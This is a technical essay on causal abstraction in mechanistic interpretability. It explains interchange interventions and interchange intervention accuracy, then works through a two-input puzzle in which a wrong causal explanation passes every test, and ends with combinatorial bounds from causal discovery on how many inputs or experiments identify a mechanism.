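# Identifying causal structure from few inputs, and what it means for testing causal explanations of neural networks

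## Causal models, interventions and how an explanation of a network is tested

A causal explanation of a neural network is a claim that some simple algorithm describes how the network turns its inputs into outputs. Such claims are the main product of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. To test an explanation, researchers run the network on some inputs, overwrite part of its internal state while it runs, and compare the output with what the algorithm gives after the corresponding change. The inputs are usually a small selection from those the network could receive, and this selection limits which explanations the experiment can tell apart. Stating that limit exactly requires a few definitions, most of them from the general theory of causation.

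### Causal models and identifiability

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the variables it depends on. The rule is the variable's mechanism, and the variables it depends on are its parents. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two variables. X is a digit from 0 to 9 and has no parents, so it is the input. Y is true or false, and its mechanism is "true if X is greater than 5".

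An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding the mechanism that would otherwise determine it. Setting X to 7 makes Y true, because Y's mechanism still runs. Setting Y to true leaves X unchanged and stops Y from responding to X. The two variables are correlated, but only X can be used to change the other.

The input domain is the set of inputs on which someone runs a model and tests claims about it. It is restricted when it leaves out inputs the model could receive. Suppose an investigator does not know Y's mechanism, assumes it is a threshold of the form "X is greater than t" for some digit t, and can try only X = 0 and X = 9. Y is false at 0 and true at 9. A threshold of 5 fits that result, but so does every other threshold from 0 to 8. Trying 5 and 6 instead would have been enough to identify the threshold, because only a threshold of 5 separates them. Without the assumption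 of a threshold, the results for 5 and 6 would not determine Y for any of the other eight digits.

A quantity is identifiable when the evidence and the stated assumptions together determine it uniquely. In Judea Pearl's general definition, which *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* restates, a quantity is identifiable within a class of models if any two models in the class that agree on the evidence also agree on the quantity. Two models in the class that match on all the evidence but differ on the quantity are therefore enough to show that it is not identifiable. For the investigator who tried 0 and 9, models with thresholds of 2 and 8 are such a pair. *Identification of causal effects in case-control studies* describes identifiability as relative, because it depends on both the data and the assumptions one is willing to make.

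### A network is a causal model with nothing hidden

A neural network is a causal model. Its variables are its inputs, its outputs and the activations of its neurons (the numbers they compute), and its mechanisms are the weighted sums and simple functions that produce each activation from earlier ones. Anyone who has the weights can work out every mechanism and set any activation to any value. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) calls networks "completely closed and controlled systems", where scientists do not face the usual difficulty in causal inference of being unable to observe everything.

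In one sense, therefore, we already know all the causal facts about a network, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out. But a list of weights gives a human reader no understanding of what the network is doing. We still have to find out whether a simpler causal model, with variables a person can follow, describes the network correctly. When there is too little evidence in this field, that simpler model is left undetermined, even though the network's mechanisms are known.

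### Causal abstraction and alignment

A simple causal model is a causal abstraction of a detailed one, such as a neural network, if matching interventions on the two have matching effects. Determining which interventions match requires an alignment, which maps each variable of the simple model to parts of the network and their values.

In the form that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use, an alignment has two components. The first sorts the network's variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable of the simple model, plus a group of leftovers that the simple model ignores. The second is a map for each group that translates its activations into values of the corresponding simple variable. Four neurons might form the group for the variable "the first two shapes are the same", for example, with some patterns of activation translating to true and others to false. Put together, these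 maps give a translation $\tau$ from states of the network to states of the simple model, and a translation $\omega$ from interventions on the one to interventions on the other. The simple model $H$ is a constructive abstraction of the network $L$ under the alignment if, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ translates,

$$\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Solve}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $L_i$ is the network with the intervention applied, and Solve gives the resulting values of all the variables. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) states the same condition in words: intervening on the network and then translating the result should agree with translating first and then performing the corresponding intervention on the simple model.

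The phrase "every intervention that $\omega$ translates" matters because an activation can be any real number, and most numbers correspond to nothing in the simple model. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define the translation by running each input through both models. They translate the activations of a group of neurons on an input into the value that the simple variable has on that input. (If two inputs produce the same activations but different values of the simple variable, the abstraction fails at once.) Activations that no input produces get no translation, so the test leaves out interventions that use them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) calls this weaker notion "input-restricted" abstraction and notes that practitioners typically use it. The investigator checks the explanation on the chosen inputs, and those inputs also determine which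 interventions there are to check. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses more generally which operations on the low-level system one allows to count as evidence for an abstraction.

### Interchange interventions

The standard operation is the interchange intervention, which many papers call activation patching. The investigator runs the network on one input, the base, while setting an internal part to the value it takes on another input, the source.

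Geiger, Lu and colleagues use the example of a network that receives three digits and outputs their sum. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two digits and then adds the third, as a person might. As a causal model, the hypothesis has inputs X, Y and Z, an intermediate variable S₁ = X + Y, a second intermediate variable W that copies Z, and the output S₁ + W. The alignment pairs S₁ with some location L₁ inside the network and W with another location, L₂.

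With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, S₁ is 3 on the base and 9 on the source. The simple model's output on the base is 6. If S₁ is forced to 9 while the third digit stays 3, the predicted output is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. To test this prediction, the investigator records the activations at L₁ while the network processes (4, 5, 6), then runs the network on (1, 2, 3), overwrites L₁ with the recorded activations, and reads the output. If the output is 12, the hypothesis passes for this pair.

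The same paper includes a network that would fail. It has three internal units, which compute x + y, x + y + z and z, and its output copies the second. The network adds correctly on every input, and its first unit holds the partial sum the hypothesis predicts, so an investigator who only read activations would think the hypothesis was confirmed. But forcing the first unit to 9 on the base input (1, 2, 3) leaves the output at 6, because nothing downstream depends on that unit. The main reason to intervene is that a network can contain information that doesn't affect its output.

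With digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and so a million ordered pairs of base and source inputs. If the network and the simple model agree on every pair, both for S₁ and for W, Geiger, Lu and colleagues conclude that the simple model is a constructive abstraction of the network.

Trained networks rarely reach perfect agreement, so researchers report a proportion. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the simple model predicts. For a set $D$ of pairs, each with a base $b$ and a source $s$,

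$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbf{1}\{N_{F\leftarrow F(s)}(b) = A_{V\leftarrow V(s)}(b)\}$$

The term in braces is 1 when the equation holds and 0 otherwise. The left side of the equation is the output of the network $N$ on the base, with the internal part $F$ forced to the value it takes on the source. The right side is the output of the algorithm $A$ after the matching intervention on its variable $V$. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) defines IIA this way over a dataset of pairs, and defines causal abstraction as agreement on every pair. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define IIA as an average over interventions drawn from a probability distribution that the investigator has to choose. Both definitions compare only final outputs. If every base is paired with itself as the source, the interventions change nothing and IIA is ordinary accuracy.

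Exhaustive testing is feasible only for toy models. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues work through a hand-built network that takes four shapes, each one of three kinds, and returns true if the first pair and the last pair are both equal or both unequal. The network has 81 possible inputs. Intervening on one of its two intermediate variables, "first pair equal" or "second pair equal", gives 6,561 combinations of base and source inputs. Intervening on both at once, each with its own source, gives 531,441.

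Investigators testing a language model have to sample its inputs. Feucht and colleagues studied how Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available language model, answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They wrote 288 questions about months from a single template, and the model answered 65.3% correctly. From the correctly answered questions they drew 4,096 random pairs, keeping 512 pairs for the final test. In one example, the base question is about two months after April and the source question is about six months after October. The investigators replace only the part of the base activations that they take to encode the starting month with the corresponding part from the source. The predicted answer is then December, two months after October. On the test pairs, interventions on the starting month had an IIA of 93.4%, and interventions on the number of months to add had an IIA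 of 97.5%. Further experiments led them to conclude that the model adds ordinary numbers (6 + 8 = 14) and only afterwards converts 14 into February. The work is careful by the standards of the field, but it covers only one question template and only questions that the model answers correctly.

### Circuits and distributed alignment search

Researchers often explain a network's behaviour by identifying a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that they claim produces the behaviour. To test this claim, they disable the connections outside the circuit, for instance by replacing their signals with averages, and check whether the behaviour persists.

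A circuit identifies the components behind a behaviour, but not necessarily which variable each one computes. Finding that out requires an alignment between variables and parts of the network, and the right alignment may not match each variable to a single neuron. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a network that computes "p and q" from inputs of 0 or 1. Its two internal neurons hold roughly 0.94p − 0.34q and 0.34p + 0.94q, and it outputs true when their sum exceeds 1.8, which gives the right answer on all four inputs. Suppose we align p with the first neuron and q with the second. With p = 0, q = 1 as the base input and p = 1, q = 1 as the source, we replace the first neuron's base value with its source value. The simple model predicts true, but the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54,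 so the network outputs false. The two activations are the pair (p, q) rotated by 20 degrees. If we rotate them back, swap the first coordinate instead and rotate the result forward again, the sum becomes 1.88 and the network outputs true, as predicted.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a rotation in a trained network. It keeps the network and the simple model fixed and uses gradient descent to adjust the rotation in small steps until swapping chosen coordinates of the rotated activations produces the outputs that the simple model predicts. Feucht and colleagues used DAS to find which parts of Llama's activations to swap. The same explanation of the "p and q" network failed under one alignment and passed under another, so the freedom to choose an alignment is itself a source of ambiguity.

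### What the definitions leave open

All of these definitions require agreement only on the inputs and interventions considered, so a wrong hypothesis can pass a test, as the addition example shows. Suppose a second network adds the second and third digits at L₁ and then adds the first. In the same test, with base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6), the source sets L₁ to 5 + 6 = 11, the base contributes 1, and the output is 12. The original hypothesis also predicts 12, even though L₁ does not hold X + Y in this network.

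The coincidence arises whenever the first and third digits change by the same amount between base and source, and here both rise by 3. This holds for 67,000 of the million possible pairs, so the wrong explanation of this second network has an IIA of 6.7% on the full input domain and 100% on the one pair above. Changing the source to (4, 5, 7) separates the two explanations, since one predicts 12 and the other 13. A discriminating input is an input, or a pair of base and source, on which two rival explanations predict different outputs. The full million pairs include many of these, but a handful of pairs may include none. On a domain of only two inputs, a model that names the wrong causes can pass every possible interchange intervention. This raises the question of what agreement establishes about a network's causal structure when the inputs and interventions are few.

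## A wrong causal model that passes the test on two inputs

The online post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a network small enough to check by hand. The network has two inputs that always take the same value in the test, but only one of them affects the output. A simple causal model in which the other input is the cause still meets the definition of causal abstraction exactly.

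### The two models

The detailed model, M, stands in for the network. It has five variables, each 0 or 1: two inputs X₁ and X₂, two intermediate variables X₃ and X₄, and an output X₅. The values that the post works out are those of these mechanisms:

$$X_3 = X_1, \qquad X_4 = X_2, \qquad X_5 = X_3$$

X₁ reaches the output through X₃. X₂ gets as far as X₄ and stops there, so changing X₂ never changes the output.

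The input domain contains only (0,0) and (1,1), so X₁ and X₂ are perfectly correlated. They are like two light switches that people always flip together, although only one is wired to the lamp.

The simple model, M\*, is a chain of three variables. Y₂ copies Y₁, and Y₃ copies Y₂. Whether this chain describes the network correctly depends on the alignment. If Y₁ corresponds to X₁, the description is right, because the first input sets X₃ and X₃ sets the output. The post's author instead matches Y₁ to X₂, while matching Y₂ to X₃ and Y₃ to X₅. The translation from network states to states of the simple model is then

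$$\tau(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4, x_5) = (x_2, x_3, x_5)$$

On this reading, M\* implies that X₂ determines X₃, which is false, and that X₃ determines the output, which is true.

### Checking the condition

Geiger and colleagues start from interventions on the network and translate them into interventions on the simple model. The post goes in the other direction. For every intervention $i$ on a single intermediate variable of the simple model, there should be a way to implement it in the network, written $\mathrm{Imp}(i)$, such that for both inputs

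$$\tau(M_{\mathrm{Imp}(i)}(x_1, x_2)) = M^*_i(\tau_1(x_1, x_2))$$

Here $\tau_1$ translates the input by taking $x_2$ and ignoring $x_1$. We implement an intervention on Y₂, the only intermediate variable in M\*, by setting X₃ to the same value. That leaves six cases to check.

| Input (X₁, X₂) | Intervention | Network state (X₁ to X₅) | Network state after translation | State of M\* (Y₁, Y₂, Y₃) |
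|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | none | (0,0,0,0,0) | (0,0,0) | (0,0,0) |
| (0,0) | Y₂ set to 0 | (0,0,0,0,0) | (0,0,0) | (0,0,0) |
| (0,0) | Y₂ set to 1 | (0,0,1,0,1) | (0,1,1) | (0,1,1) |
| (1,1) | none | (1,1,1,1,1) | (1,1,1) | (1,1,1) |
| (1,1) | Y₂ set to 0 | (1,1,0,1,0) | (1,0,0) | (1,0,0) |
| (1,1) | Y₂ set to 1 | (1,1,1,1,1) | (1,1,1) | (1,1,1) |

The last two columns match in every row, so M\* is a valid abstraction of the network under the wrong alignment. In the third row, for example, the input is (0,0) and X₃ is forced to 1. The output X₅ copies X₃ and becomes 1, while the other variables stay at 0. Keeping only the second, third and fifth values gives (0,1,1). The simple model ends in the same state when its input is 0 and Y₂ is forced to 1.

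Interchange interventions do not reveal the error either. Two inputs give four ordered pairs of base and source. When we copy X₃ from the source into the base run, the network outputs the source's value of X₁, while the simple model predicts the source's value of X₂. X₁ and X₂ are equal in each input, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 100% over all four pairs.

The interventions don't reveal the error because forcing Y₂ to a value overrides the only false part of the explanation, the mechanism that connects Y₁ to Y₂. Four of the six rows therefore test only the true part. The two rows without an intervention do involve the false connection, but X₁ and X₂ are equal in both, so a variable that copies X₁ can't be distinguished from one that copies X₂.

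### The failure on a third input

When the network receives (1,0), X₃ copies X₁ and becomes 1, and the output is also 1. The full state is (1,0,1,0,1), which translates to (0,1,1). The simple model takes its input from X₂, which is 0, so it predicts (0,0,0) and is wrong about both the intermediate variable and the output. On (0,1), the network's state translates to (1,0,0) but the simple model predicts (1,1,1), so it is wrong about the same two variables. If Y₁ is matched to X₁ instead, the same chain gives the right answer on all four inputs.

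Even with all four inputs, the interventions in the table expose no further errors. The wrong explanation passes ten of the twelve cases (four inputs under the same three conditions). It fails only on the two new inputs without an intervention, since forcing Y₂ still hides the false connection. Interchange interventions expose the error more often. Of the sixteen possible pairs, eight have a source in which X₁ and X₂ differ, and the simple model's prediction is wrong for all eight. Its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, the same as guessing an output of 0 or 1. An investigator could also expose the error by changing X₁ while leaving X₂ alone, but the two-input test excludes the resulting combination of values.

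### Whether other definitions avoid the problem

The post claims that similar formalisations have the same problem, and gives Geiger and colleagues' definition of exact transformation as an example. Constructive abstraction is a special case of exact transformation. Both require the same equation to hold, but in an exact transformation the translation τ need not come from sorting the network's variables into groups.

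The post gives no proof of this claim, but it is correct for exact transformation, as a direct check shows. We can treat the pair (X₁, X₂) as one variable with two values, (0,0) and (1,1). Setting the pair to (0,0) or (1,1) then translates into setting Y₁ to 0 or 1, respectively, and setting X₃ translates into setting Y₂ to the same value. The equation holds for each of these interventions and for all their combinations.

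For constructive abstraction the answer depends on how we write down the alignment. Geiger and colleagues translate only those interventions that set every variable in a group. If the group for Y₁ contains X₂ alone, then one of the interventions to check is setting X₂ to 1 while X₁ keeps its default value. With a default of 0, the network's output stays at 0 and the simple model predicts 1, so the definition rejects the wrong explanation. (With a default of 1, setting X₂ to 0 exposes it in the same way.)

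But the group for Y₁ could also contain both inputs. The definition permits a translation in which only (0,0) and (1,1) correspond to values of Y₁, and with that translation the explanation passes again.

This second version also shows that the rules "take the first value" and "take the second value" are the same function on (0,0) and (1,1). An alignment defined only on those two pairs cannot distinguish X₂ from X₁, so no condition on it could accept one reading and reject the other. A defender of the definition could therefore reply that it never implied X₂ was the cause, and that the mistake was to read the alignment that way. The reply seems right, but it means that an abstraction verified on this domain can't tell an investigator which input matters, which is most of what an investigator would want to know about a network with two inputs.

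### Same outputs, different mechanism

Someone could instead accept the reading that names X₂ and deny that anything is wrong with it. The network and the simple model are extensionally equivalent on (0,0) and (1,1), meaning that they give the same outputs on those inputs, whatever their inner workings. If no other inputs ever occur, one might say that M\* is a perfectly good abstraction and that its behaviour on (1,0) doesn't matter. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* comes close to this position when it considers a single, precisely delimited behaviour of one system at one time, and says it is hard to imagine what more anyone could demand than a causal explanation of this kind.

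The post's author answers that this mistakes the purpose of mechanistic interpretability, which is to learn a network's intensional properties, meaning how it computes its outputs. Someone who examines a network's mechanisms and finds that it adds its two inputs can use that knowledge to predict its output for any new pair of numbers. In the puzzle, M\* and its alignment lead to the wrong prediction on (1,0) because they give the wrong mechanism, suggesting that X₂ causes the output. On this view, the explanation was already wrong on (0,0) and (1,1), and the third input only made the error visible.

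A commenter asked whether the intended argument was that failure on the mixed inputs shows the explanation is faulty even on the restricted domain. The author agreed, adding that faithful mechanistic explanations are closely related to generalisation. A commenter also suggested adding the condition X₁ = X₂ to the explanation. The author accepted that this would make its predictions correct but denied that it would make it a good account of the mechanism. This disagreement depends on what an explanation is for.

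The example supports the narrower part of the author's conclusion well. We know which input is the cause because we wrote the mechanisms ourselves, and a model that names the other input satisfies every requirement of the definition. The author also believes that the puzzle has no easy fix and points to a fundamental limitation of causal abstraction as a route to mechanistic understanding or to guarantees about behaviour, but says that the post does not argue for this. In the example, allowing all four inputs makes the definition reject the wrong alignment, so the puzzle demonstrates a problem with applying the definition to a restricted domain. Whether a problem remains once the domain is wide enough needs a separate argument.

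*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. Its thought experiment adds a neuron to a language model that records the grammatical gender of a sentence's subject and has no outgoing connections. With a suitable alignment, gender can still appear to control whether the next verb is singular or plural. Like X₂ in the puzzle, the neuron carries information that the network never uses to produce its output. In the puzzle, two inputs that always agree are enough to create the illusion without an elaborate alignment.

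### A model that departs on the next input

One commenter on the post suggested more generally that causal models always need some assumptions about their inputs before the evidence can identify them. The commenter's reason was that for any abstraction that holds on a finite set of inputs, someone can build another detailed model on which the abstraction holds for those inputs but fails on one more.

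The commenter's construction labels the original inputs with the numbers 1 to $n$. The new detailed model ignores the label when it is $n$ or less, so it behaves exactly as the old one did. When the label is greater than $n$, the new model adds 1 to the value of every variable. The extra input repeats the first input but has the label $n+1$. The simple model describes the new detailed model correctly on all $n$ original inputs but not on the extra one.

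The post's author restated the point in a cleaner form. Suppose that all variables take natural numbers as values, that each model has one input and one output, and that M\* is an abstraction of M on the inputs 1 to $n$. Define a new model M⁺ that is the same as M except for the mechanism of its output:

$$F^{M^+}_{\text{output}} = \begin{cases} F^{M}_{\text{output}} & \text{if the input is } n \text{ or less} \\ x & \text{if the input is } n+1 \text{ or more} \end{cases}$$

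Here $x$ is any number that does not translate into the output M\* predicts for input $n+1$. The author assumes that such a number exists, which is false only if every possible output of the network translates into that one prediction. M⁺ agrees with M on the first $n$ inputs, even under any intervention on an intermediate variable, because the new branch of the mechanism depends only on the input. On input $n+1$, M⁺ outputs $x$, so M\*'s prediction is wrong.

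Suppose a network and a simple model both double their input, and the tested inputs are 1, 2 and 3. M⁺ outputs 2, 4 and 6 on these inputs, and 7 on every larger number. No test on these three inputs could reveal that the simple model and M⁺ differ on an input of 4, where the simple model outputs 8 and M⁺ outputs 7.

The author responded that "there is nothing surprising about this". Any finite set of observations is compatible with a system that behaves differently on the next one, whether the system is a thermometer, a bridge or a neural network. The author thinks people underappreciate that causal abstraction provides no guarantee about untested inputs, but sees no reason to have expected one.

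The two-input puzzle is a stronger complaint because the network in it never changes its behaviour. M⁺ is a different network from M, built to have an exception at $n+1$. The doubling model correctly describes how M⁺ produces its outputs for 1, 2 and 3, but fails at 4 because M⁺ starts doing something else there. The network in the puzzle copies X₁ to its output on (1,0), just as it does on (0,0) and (1,1). The explanation fails on (1,0) because it had the wrong input from the start. Assuming that the network has no hidden exceptions would rule out M⁺, but it would not resolve the puzzle, whose network has none.

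The definition does not include the assumptions needed to rule out either case, and the author would like mechanistic interpretability researchers to think harder about which assumptions would make their methods reasonable. The puzzle compares only two readings of a single chain, but without further assumptions many other causal models also fit the results on (0,0) and (1,1).

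## What a limited set of inputs leaves undetermined

A variable's mechanism assigns it a value for every combination of values its parents can take. An experiment reveals that value only for the combinations it produces, and only in runs that don't intervene on the variable itself, because intervening on a variable overrides its mechanism. Without further assumptions, the mechanism could assign any value for the remaining combinations.

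This rule follows from comparing two causal models with the same variables and parents, whose mechanisms agree on every combination of parent values that the experiments produce but differ on some others. If we run the same experiment on both and work forward from the inputs, each variable takes the same value in both models, because either the experimenter forces that value or the mechanisms compute it from parent values on which they agree. Even someone who could read every variable therefore couldn't tell the models apart, so by Pearl's definition, the part of the mechanism on which they differ is not identifiable.

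When an explanation is tested, the mechanisms in doubt are those of the simple model. In the two-input puzzle, forcing X₃ produced no new combination of X₁ and X₂, so the test did not determine which of them sets X₃.

### Counting the functions that remain

With $n$ inputs that are each 0 or 1, there are $2^n$ possible combinations. A function gives 0 or 1 for each of them, so there are $2^{2^n}$ functions. Testing $m$ different combinations settles $m$ of these values and leaves

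$$2^{\,2^n - m}$$

functions that fit everything the investigator has seen.

For two inputs there are 16 functions. The network in the puzzle gives 0 on (0,0) and 1 on (1,1), and four functions fit both results:

| Function | (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy X₁ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy X₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X₁ AND X₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| X₁ OR X₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

AND and OR, which use both X₁ and X₂, fit the observed outputs as well as "copy X₁" and "copy X₂" do. If the investigator adds the input (0,1), the network outputs 0, which eliminates "copy X₂" and OR. Adding (1,0) gives 1, which eliminates AND and leaves only "copy X₁".

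The number of functions that fit the results grows quickly with the number of inputs. With three inputs, testing (0,0,0) and (1,1,1) leaves 64 possible functions. If the outputs are again 0 and 1, three of the 64 copy a single input, six depend on exactly two inputs, and the other 55 depend on all three. With ten inputs, testing 1,000 of the 1,024 combinations still leaves 16,777,216 possible functions.

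Often the investigator only wants to know which inputs are parents. An input is a parent if changing it alone changes the output for at least one setting of the other inputs. Two runs can prove this if they differ only in that input and produce different outputs. The combinations (0,0) and (1,1) cannot, because they differ in both inputs. Proving that an input is *not* a parent is harder because it requires testing the input at every setting of the others, unless an assumption covers the untested settings.

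Random sampling can miss a parent. For example, suppose a circuit adds two 64-digit binary numbers and outputs the 64th digit of the sum, counting from the right. The rightmost digit of the first number is a parent of this output, because changing it can change a carry that reaches the 64th digit. This happens only if the rightmost digit of the second number is 1 and the two numbers differ in all 62 places between the rightmost and the 64th, which is true of one pair of numbers in $2^{63}$, or about one in nine quintillion.

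### Assumptions in place of inputs

Nobody tests all the inputs of a large system, so some assumption about the mechanism has to rule out most of the functions that fit the tested inputs. With a strong enough assumption, a handful of inputs can be sufficient.

Suppose an investigator knows that the output copies one of $n$ binary inputs, but not which one. Each test has two possible results, so in the worst case it eliminates at most half of the remaining candidates, and the investigator needs at least $\log_2 n$ tests. That number, rounded up, is also sufficient. The investigator can label the inputs with equal-length binary numbers, starting from 0, and set each input to the first digit of its label in the first test, the second digit in the second test, and so on. The outputs, in order, are the digits of the copied input's label.

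Eight inputs take three tests:

| | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | X₄ | X₅ | X₆ | X₇ | X₈ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Test 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Test 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the outputs are 1, 0 and 1, the system copies X₆, the only column with those values. Without the assumption that the system copies a single variable, the same three tests would leave $2^{253}$ possible functions.

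Mathematicians call such a design a separating system, which is a collection of sets where, for any two elements, at least one set contains exactly one of them. Here each set consists of the inputs that equal 1 in a given test, so a design separates the inputs if no two of them have the same value in every test. The single test (0,1) separates two inputs, but the tests (0,0) and (1,1) together do not. *Experiment Selection for Causal Discovery* (Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer, 2013) traces the $\log_2 n$ result to a 1961 paper by Alfréd Rényi.

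Inputs chosen by coin tosses do almost as well. After ten random tests on eight input variables, each of the seven wrong candidates has a 1 in 1,024 chance of having matched the right one every time, so the chance that any of them still fits the results is below 0.7%. Under this assumption, a small number of inputs is therefore not a serious obstacle unless two variables always change together, in which case adding more inputs with the same pattern doesn't help.

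But this conclusion can be wrong if the assumption is false. Suppose the system actually computes X₄ AND X₆. On the three tests it outputs 0, 0 and 1, which matches the column for X₂, an input the system ignores. The investigator would name X₂ and have no sign of the mistake, because each of the eight possible output sequences matches some input. Detecting the mistake would take further tests.

A weaker assumption is that the output is an arbitrary function of at most $k$ of the $n$ input variables. It is then enough to test a set of inputs in which every group of $2k$ variables takes every pattern of 0s and 1s. Two different functions that each depend on at most $k$ variables together depend on at most $2k$, and they disagree on some pattern of those variables. The set includes an input with that pattern, which rules out at least one of the two functions, so only one candidate can match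 all the results. Such a set is called universal. Software testers use the same construction, called a covering array, to catch faults that appear only when a few settings take particular values together.

For $k = 1$ and eight inputs, six tests are enough. In one test, every input is 0. In the other five, each input equals 1 in exactly three tests, a different three for each input. Any two selections of three out of five overlap, and each contains a test that the other lacks, so every pair of inputs takes the values (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) across these five tests. The all-zero test adds (0, 0). The six tests can also identify an output that is constant or reverses an input, which the three-test design couldn't.

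For larger $k$, a counting argument gives a sufficient number of tests, though usually not the smallest. There are 4,845 ways to choose four of 20 input variables, and each choice has 16 patterns, so a universal set for $k = 2$ has to cover 77,520 cases. A random test misses any given case with probability 15/16. After 175 random tests the expected number of missing cases is below one, so some set of 175 must miss none. With 100 variables, the same calculation gives 279. The number of tests needed rises slowly with the number of variables but steeply with $k$, because $2k$ variables have $2^{2k}$ patterns and each test shows only one of them. For $k = 10$, that means more than a million tests.

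An activation in a trained network often depends on thousands of others, so a small $k$ would be hard to defend for the network itself. A small $k$ is more plausible for the variables of a simple model, since the hypothesis is that they have few parents. The investigator then has to find inputs that vary those variables independently.

### How many experiments identify a causal graph

Causal discovery studies how to work out which variables cause which. Its results mostly concern the causal graph, which has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. A typical system is something like a set of interacting genes, whose mechanisms involve chance and can't be inspected directly. Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, summarise the general result that observational data, which are collected without disturbing the system, do not determine the effects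 of interventions unless additional assumptions are made.

Hauser and Bühlmann (2011), in *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes*, give an example with two variables. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are correlated and have no hidden common cause. Then one causes the other, but passive observation can't show which. An intervention on X₁ alone cuts any arrow into it. If X₂ still varies with X₁, the arrow runs from X₁ to X₂. If it doesn't, someone who has only the data from this intervention can't tell whether X₂ causes X₁ or the two are unconnected. Either observational data or a separate intervention on X₂ would settle it.

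Graphs that fit exactly the same observational distributions are Markov equivalent. Two graphs are equivalent when they connect the same pairs of variables, ignoring direction, and have the same colliders, which are places where two unconnected variables both point to a third. Hauser and Bühlmann extend this criterion to any set of interventions. For each intervention, they delete the arrows into the variables it forces. Two Markov equivalent graphs remain indistinguishable if they still connect the same pairs after the deletions for each intervention. Each intervention can therefore split an equivalence class into smaller ones. The theorem requires, for each variable, at least one experiment that does not force it, because nobody can learn a mechanism from runs that override it.

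Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, calculated how many experiments it takes to identify the whole graph. In their framework, an experimenter randomises some of the $N$ variables, repeatedly setting each one to a value drawn by chance, independently of the others, and records all the remaining variables.

Randomising one of two variables shows whether it directly affects the other. Randomising neither shows whether the two are connected, but not always in which direction. Randomising both reveals nothing about the connection between them. In the worst case, every pair needs two informative experiments. The experimenter can either randomise each variable in turn while recording the other, or randomise one of them in one experiment and neither in another.

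Randomising $K$ variables gives $K(N-K)$ pairs with exactly one member randomised, and this number is largest when $K$ is half of $N$. The efficient strategy is therefore to randomise half the variables, then half of each half, and so on. After $\log_2 N$ experiments every pair has been split at least once, and one purely observational experiment completes the design. Eberhardt and colleagues prove that $\log_2(N) + 1$ experiments are sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary. (When $N$ is not a power of 2, the logarithm is rounded down.)

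The table for eight inputs can also serve as a design for eight variables, with each row an experiment that randomises the variables marked 1. X₈ is randomised in all three experiments, which hides its causes, so a fourth, observational experiment is necessary. Without X₈, three experiments are enough for the other seven variables. For 100 variables, seven experiments are enough, but 99 are needed if the experimenter can randomise only one variable at a time. An intermediate limit gives a number in between. For 80 variables with at most eight randomised together, the formula in the paper gives 24 experiments.

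Hyttinen and colleagues state the requirement on pairs as a general condition and show how it changes with the assumptions. The condition above is sufficient if there are no hidden common causes, there are no feedback loops, and an assumption called faithfulness holds. An investigator who drops all three assumptions, but assumes that every variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus noise, has to randomise each member of every pair while recording the other. For 100 variables, this raises the minimum number of experiments only from seven to nine.

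Some of these assumptions are easy to grant for a neural network. Every variable can be observed, and a single pass from input to output has no feedback loops. The order of the layers also gives the direction of every possible arrow. Eberhardt and colleagues note that their bounds do not apply when prior knowledge restricts the possible graphs, and that fewer experiments may then be enough.

Seven experiments require many more than seven inputs. Eberhardt and colleagues describe the bounds as "combinatorial rather than statistical", and each experiment stands for as many runs as it takes to measure the probabilities exactly. Hyttinen and colleagues also require the randomisation to give every combination of values some chance of occurring. An experiment that randomises 50 binary variables draws from $2^{50}$ combinations, about a thousand trillion. The number of experiments is small because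 each one is assumed to include varied inputs, which a restricted input domain doesn't provide.

### Circuits whose output alone is visible

Causal discovery normally assumes that the experimenter can record every variable the experiment does not intervene on, but interchange interventions compare only final outputs. *Learning a circuit by injecting values* (2006) is a closer theoretical match. It studies circuits made of wires, each with a gate that computes its value from other wires. The experimenter can force any set of wires, including the input wires, to any values, which is called value injection, but can see only the output wire.

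*Learning large-alphabet and analog circuits with value injection queries* (Angluin, Aspnes and colleagues, 2008) counts two circuits as behaviourally equivalent if they give the same output in every value injection experiment. No experiment can distinguish equivalent circuits, even when their gates differ. For example, if a wire has no path to the output, its gate could compute anything. The goal is therefore only to find a circuit equivalent to the hidden one.

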